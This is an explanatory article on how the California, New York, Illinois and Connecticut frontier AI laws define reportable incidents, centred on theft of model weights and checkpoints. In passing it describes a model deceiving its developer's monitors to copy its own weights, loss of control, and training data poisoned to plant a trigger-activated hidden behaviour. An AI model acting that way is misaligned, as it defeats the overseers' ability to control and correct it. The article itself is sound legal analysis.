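# Which threats and harms state AI security laws cover

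## The laws, the bills and the two kinds of threat

State AI security laws are US state laws that place duties on the companies that train the most powerful AI models. Most of the duties concern disclosure. A developer must publish how it guards against disaster, report certain incidents to the state, and leave its employees free to raise concerns. California enacted the first such law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025, and New York, Illinois and Connecticut have since passed their own. There is no federal equivalent. Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, that Congress had stalled by June while the states went ahead despite the president's warning.

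The laws leave out much of what can go wrong with a powerful model. Whether a law covers a given event depends almost entirely on its few pages of definitions, which set out the developers, models and harms that count.

### Threats to a model and threats from a model

A threat to a model is something that people do to it, such as when an intruder breaks into the servers that hold it, an employee copies it to a private drive, or a saboteur alters it. A threat from a model is harm that the model causes or helps to cause, for example by guiding someone through making a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision, or escaping its developer's control. The defenses are largely different, with access controls and staff vetting used to prevent theft, and testing and monitoring used to protect the public.

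One statute usually defines both threats to a model and threats from it. In California, New York and Illinois, the term "critical safety incident" covers theft of a model and tampering with it, if death or bodily injury results, along with several kinds of harm from the model itself. There is a practical reason to define them together, since theft of a model can lead to harm from it. Someone who steals a model that can help with weapons may get that help without the restrictions its maker put in place.

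### Weights, training and checkpoints

The thief wants the model weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. A large model has many billions of them, but they are stored in files, so a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place.

Some safeguards run on the developer's own servers, including filters on requests and answers, checks on who holds an account, and monitoring for abuse. These don't apply when a thief runs a stolen copy of the model on other machines. The developer also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. The copy keeps that training, but whoever holds the weights can weaken or remove the refusals with a modest amount of further training. The developer cannot recall the copy or switch it off. Running it requires capable hardware, but far less than training the model did.

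Training sets the values of a model's weights. The developer's software shows the model an enormous amount of text and other data, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights to reduce it, repeating this for weeks or months. The developer then fine-tunes the model on chosen examples and uses reinforcement learning to reward good outputs. Much of a model's training to refuse requests happens in these later stages. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that it can recover from a hardware failure without starting over. A late checkpoint can be nearly as capable as the finished model and may have had little of the refusal training. None of the four laws mentions checkpoints in its frontier provisions, so their status under each law depends on how it defines a weight and a model.

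### Which developers the laws cover

Who has duties depends on two numbers. The first is the number of computing operations used to train a model. The text of SB 53, reproduced in the online archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need over 3,000 years to perform 10^26, and 10,000 such chips at full speed would need about 116 days.

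The computing total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change that the developer makes. A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model or has started to. California and New York also count the computing that this person "intends to use", so a company can qualify on the first day of a large run. A firm that only fine-tunes somebody else's model probably does not qualify, because the definition refers to the computing that the person has used or intends to use, though the wording leaves some room for argument.

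The second number is a revenue threshold. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had annual gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a small laboratory controlled by a giant company is large. Money raised from investors is not revenue, so a start-up that has raised billions but sold almost nothing is not large, however much computing it uses.

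Illinois, New York and Connecticut use the same two figures. However, the frontier section of Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) attaches the 10^26 figure to the developer and does not separately define "frontier model", although its definition of catastrophic risk uses that phrase. A court would presumably apply the developer's threshold to the model, but the text leaves this open.

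The figures may also change. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and each year after, whether the legislature should update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer.

### The enacted laws

The table lists the main terms of each law. The New York terms come from the bill text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois terms from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

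| Law | Effective dates | Who is covered | Duties | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | All: transparency report with each new model, incident reports, no false statements about catastrophic risk, no retaliation against whistleblowers. Large: also a frontier AI framework, summaries of risk assessments, an anonymous internal reporting channel | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | $1 million per violation (large developers only) |
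| New York RAISE Act, as amended by S8828 | January 1, 2027 | The same two tiers, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | As in California, but with no whistleblower section. Large: also a disclosure statement, renewed every two years, and a share of the state's costs | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred; 24 hours if risk is imminent | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one (large developers only); $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement |
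| Illinois SB 315 (Public Act 104-0538) | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | The same two tiers | As in California. Large: also a yearly disclosure statement, a fee and a yearly independent audit | 72 hours from having reason to believe that an incident occurred; 24 hours if risk is imminent | As in New York |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15, section 2 | October 1, 2026; internal channel by January 1, 2027 | Frontier developers doing business in the state | All: no retaliation against whistleblowers, notice to employees of their rights. Large: also an anonymous internal reporting channel | None | $1,000 per violation (any frontier developer) |

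Connecticut's frontier section protects whistleblowers but, unlike the other states' laws, requires neither a framework nor an incident report. It takes up about five pages of a 74-page act that also covers topics such as AI companions and subscriptions. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts only California, New York and Illinois as states with frontier oversight laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

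In the other three states, a frontier developer below the revenue line must still report incidents and must not lie about catastrophic risk, but the main penalty clause applies only to large developers. Only the attorney general can sue for those penalties. Under California's separate whistleblower chapter, employees can sue on their own, ask a court for an injunction and recover attorney's fees.

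California's law is the only one of the four with reporting duties already in force. It took effect in January, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Developers there report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, whose first annual summary, with names removed, is due from January 1, 2027. The public therefore has no official count yet of the events that have met the definition.

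New York replaced the first version of its RAISE Act before it took effect, so descriptions of the act from 2025 concern a text that will never apply. The legislature passed that version in June 2025. It was built around the term "critical harm", which California's SB 1047 had also used before the governor vetoed that bill in 2024. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York bill in December 2025 but objected in a memorandum that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and the resulting bill, S8828, aligned the act with California's enacted law. It did so by repealing the earlier article and adding a new one in its place. The law firm Davis Polk (2026)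 gives March 27, 2026 as the date she signed the final version. Bills with other wordings are still pending elsewhere.

New York has since begun preparing to enforce the law. *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026) reported that the new Department of Financial Services office that will administer it was opening its registration portal for large developers in November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Large developers there must file disclosure statements from the start of 2027, but have another year before the framework and the first audit are due.

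Federal law could still displace some or all of these state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it. Who has the power to preempt state law is in dispute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported at the end of November that EPIC had contested every federal move toward preemption since December 2025. Short of preemption, California, New York and Illinois let a developer meet their incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent. Illinois also requires that standard to include independent audits.

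### What depends on a definition

Whether a law covers an event can depend on which duty is in question, because each law attaches several duties to its definitions and the duties use those definitions in different ways. Suppose someone copies the unreleased weights of a large developer's frontier model in California, and nobody has come to harm.

The frontier AI framework addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. It must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by outsiders or its own staff. This duty applies even if no injury occurs. If someone manages to copy the weights because the developer ignored its own published practices, the developer has broken the law and faces a penalty.

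Developers must report a "critical safety incident", a term that mostly covers harm that has already happened. In this hypothetical, the developer does not have to report the theft to the state, because it has hurt no one.

The ban on false statements applies even if no incident has occurred. A frontier developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, and a large frontier developer must not misstate its compliance with its framework. If the company in the example announced that it had fully followed its security practices, knowing that it had not, the announcement itself would be a violation. A statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

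Whistleblower protection uses both terms. The incident definition helps determine who is protected, since a "covered employee" is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. These employees may disclose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk or, in California and Illinois, any violation of the act's other duties. A security engineer could therefore report the ignored practices to the attorney general although the company had no incident to report. California uses a wider incident definition to identify covered employees, one that includes damage to property. Connecticut uses its list of incidents only to identify these employees.

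### The questions to ask of any event

Definitions exclude more events from incident reporting than from the other duties, so it helps to take the reporting questions in a fixed order. If the answer to any of the first three is "no", the event doesn't have to be reported, though the framework and the other duties may still apply.

1. Does the law cover the developer? It must have trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations. Its revenue decides whether it is large, which matters for penalties more than for the duty to report. New York also requires a connection between the model and the state, and exempts accredited universities there for their academic research on AI.

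2. Does the law cover the thing that someone took or changed? The weights of a frontier model count. Source code, training data and customer records do not, however valuable they may be. Where the harm comes from a model, the matching question is whether that model is a frontier model.

3. Did the required harm follow? For theft or tampering, this means death or bodily injury. Other entries in the definition set other conditions, and one of them, a model's deception of its own developer, requires increased risk instead of actual injury.

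4. Does an exclusion apply? The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. These exclusions belong to catastrophic risk alone. A theft of weights that leads to someone's injury is a separate entry in the incident definition, and the developer must report it whether or not the risk was catastrophic.

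## Deciding whether theft of or tampering with a model is covered

A developer must report a theft of weights to the state only if the theft is a "critical safety incident", a term California and New York define in the same words. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois act closely tracks their definitions, so the same reading should hold in Illinois.

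### The four parts of the definition

Any one of these events is a critical safety incident:

1. Unauthorized access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights, if death or bodily injury results.
2. Harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it.

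Only deception by the model needs no harm.

The theft part covers both outsiders and employees. Access means reaching the weights, even without copying them. Modification covers tampering, such as training away a model's refusals or planting a hidden behavior that a certain phrase sets off. An engineer might have permission to work with the weights but not to take them home. If she copies them to a private drive, the exfiltration is unauthorized even though her access was authorized. A customer who misuses an account never reaches the weights, so that abuse is not theft in this sense.

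One injured person is enough to meet the injury requirement, and the injury need not be serious. A catastrophic risk, by contrast, involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Financial loss alone, however large, does not satisfy the theft part.

The laws do not specify how direct the link between theft and injury must be. Suppose a thief sells the weights, the buyer uses the model to disable a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The theft has arguably resulted in a death. The developer may never find out, though, because the stolen copy runs on other people's machines and the developer has no logs of its use.

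The wording also affects reporting deadlines. California's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of a critical safety incident, and a theft does not become one until somebody is hurt. A company could know about a theft for months before the 15 days began. The 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois likewise apply only once an incident has occurred. In Illinois, the report goes to both the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

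The 24-hour deadline for emergencies does not fill this gap, because it applies only when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Under the theft part, a theft that threatens lives but has not yet hurt anyone is not such an incident, so the deadline can apply only after a first injury.

A developer can always report a theft voluntarily, but the report is then less certain to stay confidential. California exempts reports of critical safety incidents from its public records law. A theft that hurt nobody may not count as a critical safety incident, so the developer might have to rely on another exemption to keep its report private.

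A theft can also become reportable under the other parts of the definition. If someone used stolen weights to run an unsupervised cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of property, the developer might have to report it as harm from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody was hurt. If the attack did $900 million of damage and hurt nobody, no part of the definition would clearly apply.

Under the deception part, a company must report a model that deceives its monitors in order to copy its own weights elsewhere, even if no one is hurt, provided that the episode demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Oddly, if an employee deceives the monitors and copies the weights, the company doesn't have to report it unless someone is hurt.

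### How the injury requirement entered the text

The injury requirement was a late addition. Some earlier drafts required reporting a theft only if it increased risk, while others required reporting any theft.

SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" within 72 hours. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), such incidents included theft, misappropriation, inadvertent release or escape of a model's weights, and unauthorized access to them, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from listed causes, or other harm of comparable gravity.

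New York's first RAISE Act took the same approach. An earlier print of the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025, published by the New York State Senate, lists the same events involving model weights and sets the same 72-hour period. Its test differs slightly, requiring the incident to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm".

Under either test, a developer would have had to judge what a thief might do. A criminal group's theft of a model that can help with biological weapons would surely count, but theft of a model with few dangerous abilities might not. The older lists also cover accidents more clearly than the enacted wording does. If an employee posts the weights on a public website by mistake, that is an inadvertent release, but it is less clear whether it is "unauthorized" access or exfiltration.

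SB 53 at first went further than both bills. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on July 16, 2025, shows that the bill then covered any unauthorized access to, modification or exfiltration of weights, even if the developer found no harm or added risk. The wording referred to foundation models in general, so it also covered a large developer's smaller general-purpose models. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to many amendments at that stage, but none changed the part on theft.

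The version dated September 5, which became law, was narrower in almost every part.

| Event | July 2025, with the committee's amendments | September 5, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with weights | Reportable in every case | Reportable only if death or bodily injury results |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Reportable | Reportable, with a narrower definition of catastrophic risk |
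| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, bodily injury or property loss | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer by a model | Reportable outside tests designed to elicit it | The same, but only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A model reaching one of its developer's danger thresholds for the first time | Reportable | Removed |

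The enacted September text is broader than the July bill in one respect, because it places the reporting duty on every frontier developer, regardless of revenue, and not just on large developers.

Lawmakers therefore added the injury requirement to the bill between July 16 and September 5. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained the change in a second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), for a September 11 hearing. It lists the ways lawmakers had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", including limiting some types of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The Assembly's floor analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), repeats the list and describes reportable incidents as ones that "have materialized".

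Neither committee analysis names anyone who asked for the injury requirement, but the objections printed in July offer some clues. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups complained that a developer could not report incidents in systems that other companies control, and asked lawmakers to remove "vague triggers" and allow more time for investigation. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, came closer to asking for a harm condition. It objected to holding companies liable for "what a model might enable rather than what it has demonstrably done", although it was discussing catastrophic risk, not theft. So lawmakers narrowed the incident definition to satisfy the bill's opponents, mostly business groups, but it is unclear which of them, if any, wanted to exclude theft that caused no injury.

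In both July and September, the committee wrote that the reporting system would help identify and mitigate potential harms before they escalated into catastrophes. But under the injury requirement, the state learns of a theft only after it has hurt someone, unless the developer reports it voluntarily.

S8828 added the requirement to New York law by replacing the 2025 article's risk-based test with California's four-part definition. Illinois then enacted what Davis Wright Tremaine calls the same core regulatory template.

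New York may be able to widen reporting under its act without a new statute. The New York State Senate text allows the office that administers the act to consider additional reporting requirements that would facilitate safety and transparency. A rule on thefts that injure nobody might fit within that power. A developer could object that the legislature chose the injury requirement and that an agency cannot undo that choice by regulation. The act's examples, which include information gathered after an incident and copies of frameworks, do not settle whether the office could adopt such a rule.

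### The duty to describe how weights are secured

A theft that nobody has to report may still show that the developer breached its frontier AI framework. California and New York require a large developer to describe in this framework how it secures its "unreleased model weights" against unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists cybersecurity among the subjects of the Illinois framework too.

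The laws do not set a minimum level of security. A company with modest protections complies if it describes them accurately and follows them, and a theft that succeeds despite those protections is not a violation. By contrast, SB 1047 would have required developers to put in place, before training began, reasonable administrative, technical and physical protections suited to the model's risks, including protections against sophisticated and well-funded attackers.

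The trade groups objected to how much the framework would have to disclose. The July version of SB 53 called for a description "in specific detail". In a letter reprinted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the groups compared this to a bank putting the locations of its security cameras online. The September text requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" each subject, and the groups wrote that they appreciated the change. The documents link this amendment to a specific objection, which they don't do for the injury requirement.

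New York's wording is stricter, requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject. But in both states, the company may redact what is necessary to protect its cybersecurity, as long as it explains the nature of the redaction and keeps the full text for five years. The public may therefore learn little about how a company protects its weights.

The clause on unreleased weights does not apply to frontier developers below the revenue threshold, because they are not required to have a framework. Unlike the incident definition, it refers to modification and transfer but not to access. It may therefore not cover an intruder who secretly runs the model on the company's own servers without changing or moving the weights.

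A larger problem is that the laws do not define "unreleased". Most leading companies sell access to their models over the internet but keep the weights secret, and it is unclear whether those weights still count as unreleased once the model is on sale.

If "unreleased" describes the weights, the clause covers the weights of a model already on the market, because the company has never given them out. The purpose of the clause favors this reading, since a thief gains as much from these weights as from those of a model still in the laboratory.

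If it describes the model, the clause stops applying on the day of the launch, so it doesn't cover the secret weights of any model that a company has already released, including its most widely used ones. The rest of the statute gives this reading some support. A transparency report must state the "release date of the frontier model", where "release" plainly means making the model available, not publishing its weights.

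A cautious developer would describe in its framework how it protects all secret weights. This would mostly remove the ambiguity, because the developer must comply with the framework it has written. A developer that took the narrower reading could limit its commitments to models it has not yet launched.

### Risk from storing a model

Secret weights of a released model may still be covered through the definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a foreseeable and material risk arising from a frontier developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. A company that keeps weights on a badly protected server is storing a model, and if a thief could use that model to cause a disaster, the storage may materially contribute to the disaster.

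Legislators have kept the word "storage" more consistently than the rest of the language on theft. It was in SB 1047, the first RAISE Act and the July version of SB 53, and it is in all four enacted laws. Nothing limits the word to unreleased models.

The framework as a whole must address catastrophic risks, including those from storing a model, so a large developer that sees a serious danger of theft should assess and mitigate it even if the clause on unreleased weights does not apply. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers risk from storage, and it applies to smaller frontier developers too. A start-up that told the public its weights were safe from foreign spies, while knowing that they were on an unprotected server, could violate the ban before any theft took place.

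However, the storage wording leaves out most ordinary theft. A single incident must threaten harm above the casualty or dollar threshold, and it must involve the model doing one of the listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. If a competitor steals weights to avoid the cost of training, the victim may lose billions of dollars without any catastrophic risk in the legal sense, because the loss comes from a person's theft rather than the model's own conduct.

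It may also be hard to tell how much a developer's storage of a model contributed to what a thief did later. The earlier print of the RAISE Act counted a harm inflicted by another person against the developer only if the developer's activities made the harm substantially easier or more likely. The enacted California and New York laws have no such rule and rely on the phrase "materially contribute". New York's law adds that a large developer may still argue that someone else was responsible.

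Coverage may also depend on where the weights are kept. A developer that keeps them on rented servers, as companies often do, is presumably still storing the model. If the developer has given the weights to a business partner and a thief takes them from the partner, "storage" by the developer is a less natural description. "Deployment" may fit better, since California and New York define it to include making a model available to a third party for use or copying.

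### Connecticut's covered-employee clause

Connecticut's act has wider wording on theft but attaches a much smaller consequence to it. The act defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing certain risks. The first of these risks is unauthorized access to, or modification or exfiltration of, model weights that causes death, bodily injury, or "any damage to, or loss of, covered property".

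The property part of this clause has no minimum dollar amount. The clause refers to the weights of a foundation model, so it covers a frontier developer's smaller general-purpose models. Covered property is "tangible or intangible property" but not equity, so a fall in the value of the company's shares does not count.

If property can be intangible, the loss of the weights might itself meet the harm condition. Every successful theft of valuable weights would then cause a loss of covered property, so the condition would hardly limit what the law covers.

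There is a reasonable case for this reading. Weights are among an AI company's most valuable assets, and US law commonly treats trade secrets as property. A trade secret can lose its value when others obtain it, even though the owner still has the original. The exclusion of equity also suggests that the drafters considered a company's own financial losses and chose to leave out only one kind.

One argument against counting the theft itself as a "loss" is the ordinary meaning of the word, since a thief who copies weights leaves the developer with everything it had before. The exfiltration must also *cause* the loss, which suggests two separate events. Courts generally avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless, and the loss condition would be close to pointless if nearly every theft satisfied it. The exclusion of equity can also be read as a sign that the drafters cared about damage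 to other people and not to the developer's finances.

The question is unsettled, and the section has been in force only since October 1, 2026. Coverage is easier to argue for tampering than for copying, because someone who corrupts the weights has damaged them, and someone who deletes the only copy has plainly caused a loss. A similar argument could arise under California's whistleblower chapter, which also refers to property damage in defining which employees are covered.

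The answer would seldom change who is protected. An engineer whose job is to prevent theft of weights is already responsible for the risk of thefts that lead to injury, so either reading covers them. The answer would matter mainly for someone with a purely commercial role, such as a manager who protects trade secrets.

Even for a covered employee, the special protection depends on a danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A theft that threatens only profits does not meet that test, though the state's general whistleblower statute may still protect the employee.

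### One theft under each wording

Suppose an engineer at a large frontier developer copies the weights of a finished but unreleased frontier model onto a drive and takes them to a rival start-up. The developer finds out a week later. The start-up wants to build a commercial product, and nobody has been hurt. (Theft of a partly trained model raises further questions.)

| Wording | Must the company report the theft to the state? | What decides the answer |
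|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Perhaps, within 72 hours | Whether the theft demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm |
| RAISE Act, earlier print | Perhaps, within 72 hours | Whether the theft provides demonstrable evidence of an increased risk |
| SB 53 in July 2025 | Yes, within 15 days | The unauthorized copying alone |
| SB 53 as enacted, the amended RAISE Act and the Illinois act | No | Nobody has died or suffered bodily injury |
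| Connecticut's act | No | The frontier section has no duty to report incidents |

Under the two older bills, the company and the state could disagree about whether the start-up's case is covered. The company might say that a rival with ordinary commercial aims is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. The state might answer that a powerful model is now on less secure machines, where its developer cannot monitor it or switch it off. The July version of SB 53 would have made that argument unnecessary.

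Under the enacted laws, the outcome depends on whether the company followed its own framework. If the company promised in the framework that no single employee could copy the weights but never put that control in place, it failed to comply, and the attorney general could seek a civil penalty. If it followed every practice it described and the engineer got around them, there is no violation.

Small changes to the facts can change these answers. If the model were already on sale, the company could argue that its weights were no longer "unreleased", and the state would have to rely on the wider duty to manage catastrophic risk, including risk from storage. If the developer had revenue below $500 million, it would have no framework to violate. If criminals later obtained the start-up's copy and used it in an attack that injured one person, the original theft would arguably have resulted in bodily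 injury. In California, the company would have to report the incident within 15 days of discovering that connection.

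## Applying the definitions to theft during training

A thief who gets into a developer's systems during a training run can take much more than the weights. The incident definitions cover only the weights, and it is unclear whether that coverage begins on the first day of the run.

### What a thief can take

California, New York and Illinois define a model weight as a single "numerical parameter" of a frontier model, one that training adjusts and that affects how the model turns inputs into outputs. The table applies this definition to what a thief might find partway through a training run.

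| What the thief takes | Is it a model weight? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Yes, if the model already counts as a frontier model | It is a saved copy of the weights |
| Optimizer state (figures that the training software uses to calculate its next adjustment, often saved with a checkpoint) | No | It plays no part in turning inputs into outputs |
| Training data | No | The model learns from the data, but the data are not part of the model |
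| Code | No | It is a set of instructions, not numbers that training adjusts |
| Architecture (the design of the model's layers and connections) | No | It affects the outputs, but people choose it |
| Training settings, such as the size of each adjustment | No | They are numbers, but engineers set them and they are not in the model |
| Research results, such as records of which methods failed | No | They are knowledge about training |

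Some of the excluded items can be worth as much as the weights. A stolen checkpoint gives a rival one model, which newer models will soon overtake, while code, settings and research results can help the rival train its own models more cheaply for years. If a thief takes all the code, settings and research results but no weights, the theft entry in the incident definition does not apply, even if someone later dies as a result. Trade secret and computer crime law may still apply.

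A thief who gets only some of the weights has still taken model weights, because the definition describes a single parameter. This matters during training, when the developer's software spreads a large model over many chips and may save each checkpoint as many separate files.

Tampering with training data is harder to classify. A saboteur can add documents that teach the model a hidden behavior, but the developer's own software changes the weights when it trains on them. If an employee secretly alters the data, the state could argue that he caused an unauthorized modification of the weights. The argument is weaker if an outsider posts the documents on a public website and the developer collects them, since the developer chose to train on what it found there.

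### When a partly trained model becomes a frontier model

Suppose a company plans a training run of 3 x 10^26 operations at a steady pace over 90 days. On day 27, when the run has used 9 x 10^25 operations, someone copies a checkpoint. The run would pass 10^26 operations on day 30.

In California, the company is probably a frontier developer from the first day of training, because the definition includes a person who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model and "intends to use" enough computing power. But the text of SB 53 in AGORA defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and the stolen checkpoint had not reached that figure.

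On a literal reading, the law does not cover the checkpoint. Its definition of a developer refers to the future but its definition of a model refers to the past, and courts usually assume that such a difference is deliberate. A fixed threshold also provides certainty, because a company can add up the operations it has used, while an outsider would have trouble proving how many more it intended to use. The company might abandon the run on day 28, in which case no frontier model would ever exist.

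The other reading relies on the definition of a frontier developer, which includes someone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model but still intends to use the necessary computing power. That wording makes sense only if a model can count as a frontier model before it reaches the threshold. The definition of a model weight also supports this view, because it refers to a parameter that "is adjusted" through training, which fits a model that is still changing. On this reading, the law covers the checkpoint because it comes from a run that the company meant to take past 10^26.

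The second reading seems stronger in California and New York, because the literal one gives the words "intends to use" little effect. Under the literal reading, a company on its first large training run would be a frontier developer for 30 days without having a frontier model for its duties to protect.

The injury requirement may also help the state. A theft becomes reportable only when someone is hurt, and the training run may have finished by then. If so, the model would plainly have been trained with 3 x 10^26 operations, and the company would have to argue that the stolen numbers were not weights of that model, although they were earlier values of the same parameters.

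The possible gap is the part of the planned run that comes before 10^26. That is the first third of this run, the first tenth of a run of 10^27, and about the first 91% of a run of 1.1 x 10^26. A developer that builds on an earlier model may have no gap, because the total includes the original run. If the earlier model is already above 10^26, every later checkpoint is too.

The states' choices of tense affect how convincing each reading is.

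| State | Who is a frontier developer | Whose weights count | Does the theft wording cover the day-27 checkpoint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | A person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing | A model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations | Probably |
| Illinois | A person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model | A model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations | Less certain |
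| Connecticut | A person who "intends to train, initiates the training of or trains" a foundation model with enough computing | Any foundation model | Yes, but only for deciding which employees are covered |

Illinois's definition of a frontier developer omits "intends to use" and covers a person who trains or initiates training "using computing power that meets" the threshold. A company on its first large run could argue that it is not yet a frontier developer because it has not used that much computing power. The state could answer that no company has used 10^26 operations when it starts a run, so "initiates" would mean nothing unless planned computing counted. A company that has already trained a frontier model could not make the first argument, but it could still argue that the stolen checkpoint was below the threshold.

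There is little question about whether Connecticut's definitions apply during training. The law's term "model weights" applies to foundation models of any size, and the law covers developers that only intend to train one above the threshold. An engineer who protects checkpoints from theft could therefore be a covered employee even before the training run starts.

New York's act may also not cover a model in training, because it requires a connection with the state. A popular model will have that connection soon after launch, but before then it has no customers. If a company trains the model in Texas with staff in California, the act may not apply yet. Some work by researchers in a New York office would probably be enough for the act to apply.

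The two readings also matter for the frontier AI framework, which applies to a large developer's frontier models and must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights. A checkpoint from a model in training is clearly unreleased, so coverage depends on whether the model counts as a frontier model. A developer is unlikely to protect a run differently before and after it passes 10^26 operations. If its framework promises to protect all checkpoints, the developer would struggle to argue later that the promise applied only after the run passed that threshold.

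### SB 1047's duty before training

SB 1047 avoided much of this problem by requiring security before the training run began. The bill text in AGORA applied to a "covered model", which until 2027 would mainly have meant a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The developer had to put protections in place "before beginning to initially train" such a model. These had to guard against unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe post-training modifications, "including from advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". The developer also had to be able to stop the training promptly.

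SB 1047 thus used the term "covered model" for models that had not yet been trained. Senator Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and the later SB 53, which gives some support to reading "frontier model" in SB 53 the same way.

The bill defined an advanced persistent threat as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources that can attack by several routes, including hacking, physical entry and deception. Such an adversary typically wants to stay inside an organization's computer systems so that it can copy information, disrupt the organization's work or prepare to do so later. Security specialists use the term mainly for state intelligence services and groups that work for them.

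Critics objected that no company can be sure of stopping a state. Large software systems contain flaws that nobody has found, an attacker can trick or bribe employees, and states have broken into well-protected government agencies and banks. A developer also relies on suppliers it does not control. The bill's yearly audit would have added another outside company, and an intruder could target the auditor first, then use its connection to the developer.

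The bill required "reasonable" protections that were "appropriate in light of the risks", so a successful theft would not by itself have been a violation. The law firm Pillsbury (2024) told companies that their measures "can be tiered to the risk". A developer that took reasonable precautions and still lost its weights to a foreign intelligence service would have had a good defense.

Even so, a developer would have had to choose its protections before training, when it could only estimate what the model would be able to do. If the model might help someone kill thousands of people, a court could decide that only protection against a state was appropriate. A company that could not provide it might have had to cancel the run. Supporters of the bill could accept that result, arguing that a company should not build a model so dangerous if it cannot protect it. Pillsbury put the penalty for getting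 this judgment wrong at up to 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a $100 million run, that is up to $10 million and $30 million.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the first RAISE Act, which the legislature passed that June, also mentioned sophisticated actors. But it required a large developer to have a written protocol describing reasonable protections before deploying a frontier model, not before training one. A large developer also had to be a person that "has trained" a frontier model, so a company training its first one would have had no duties under the act until it had trained the model.

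Illinois also requires audits. It addressed the critics' point about auditors by allowing developers to make auditors work on the developers' premises and to restrict copying and note-taking.

### How well developers protect their weights

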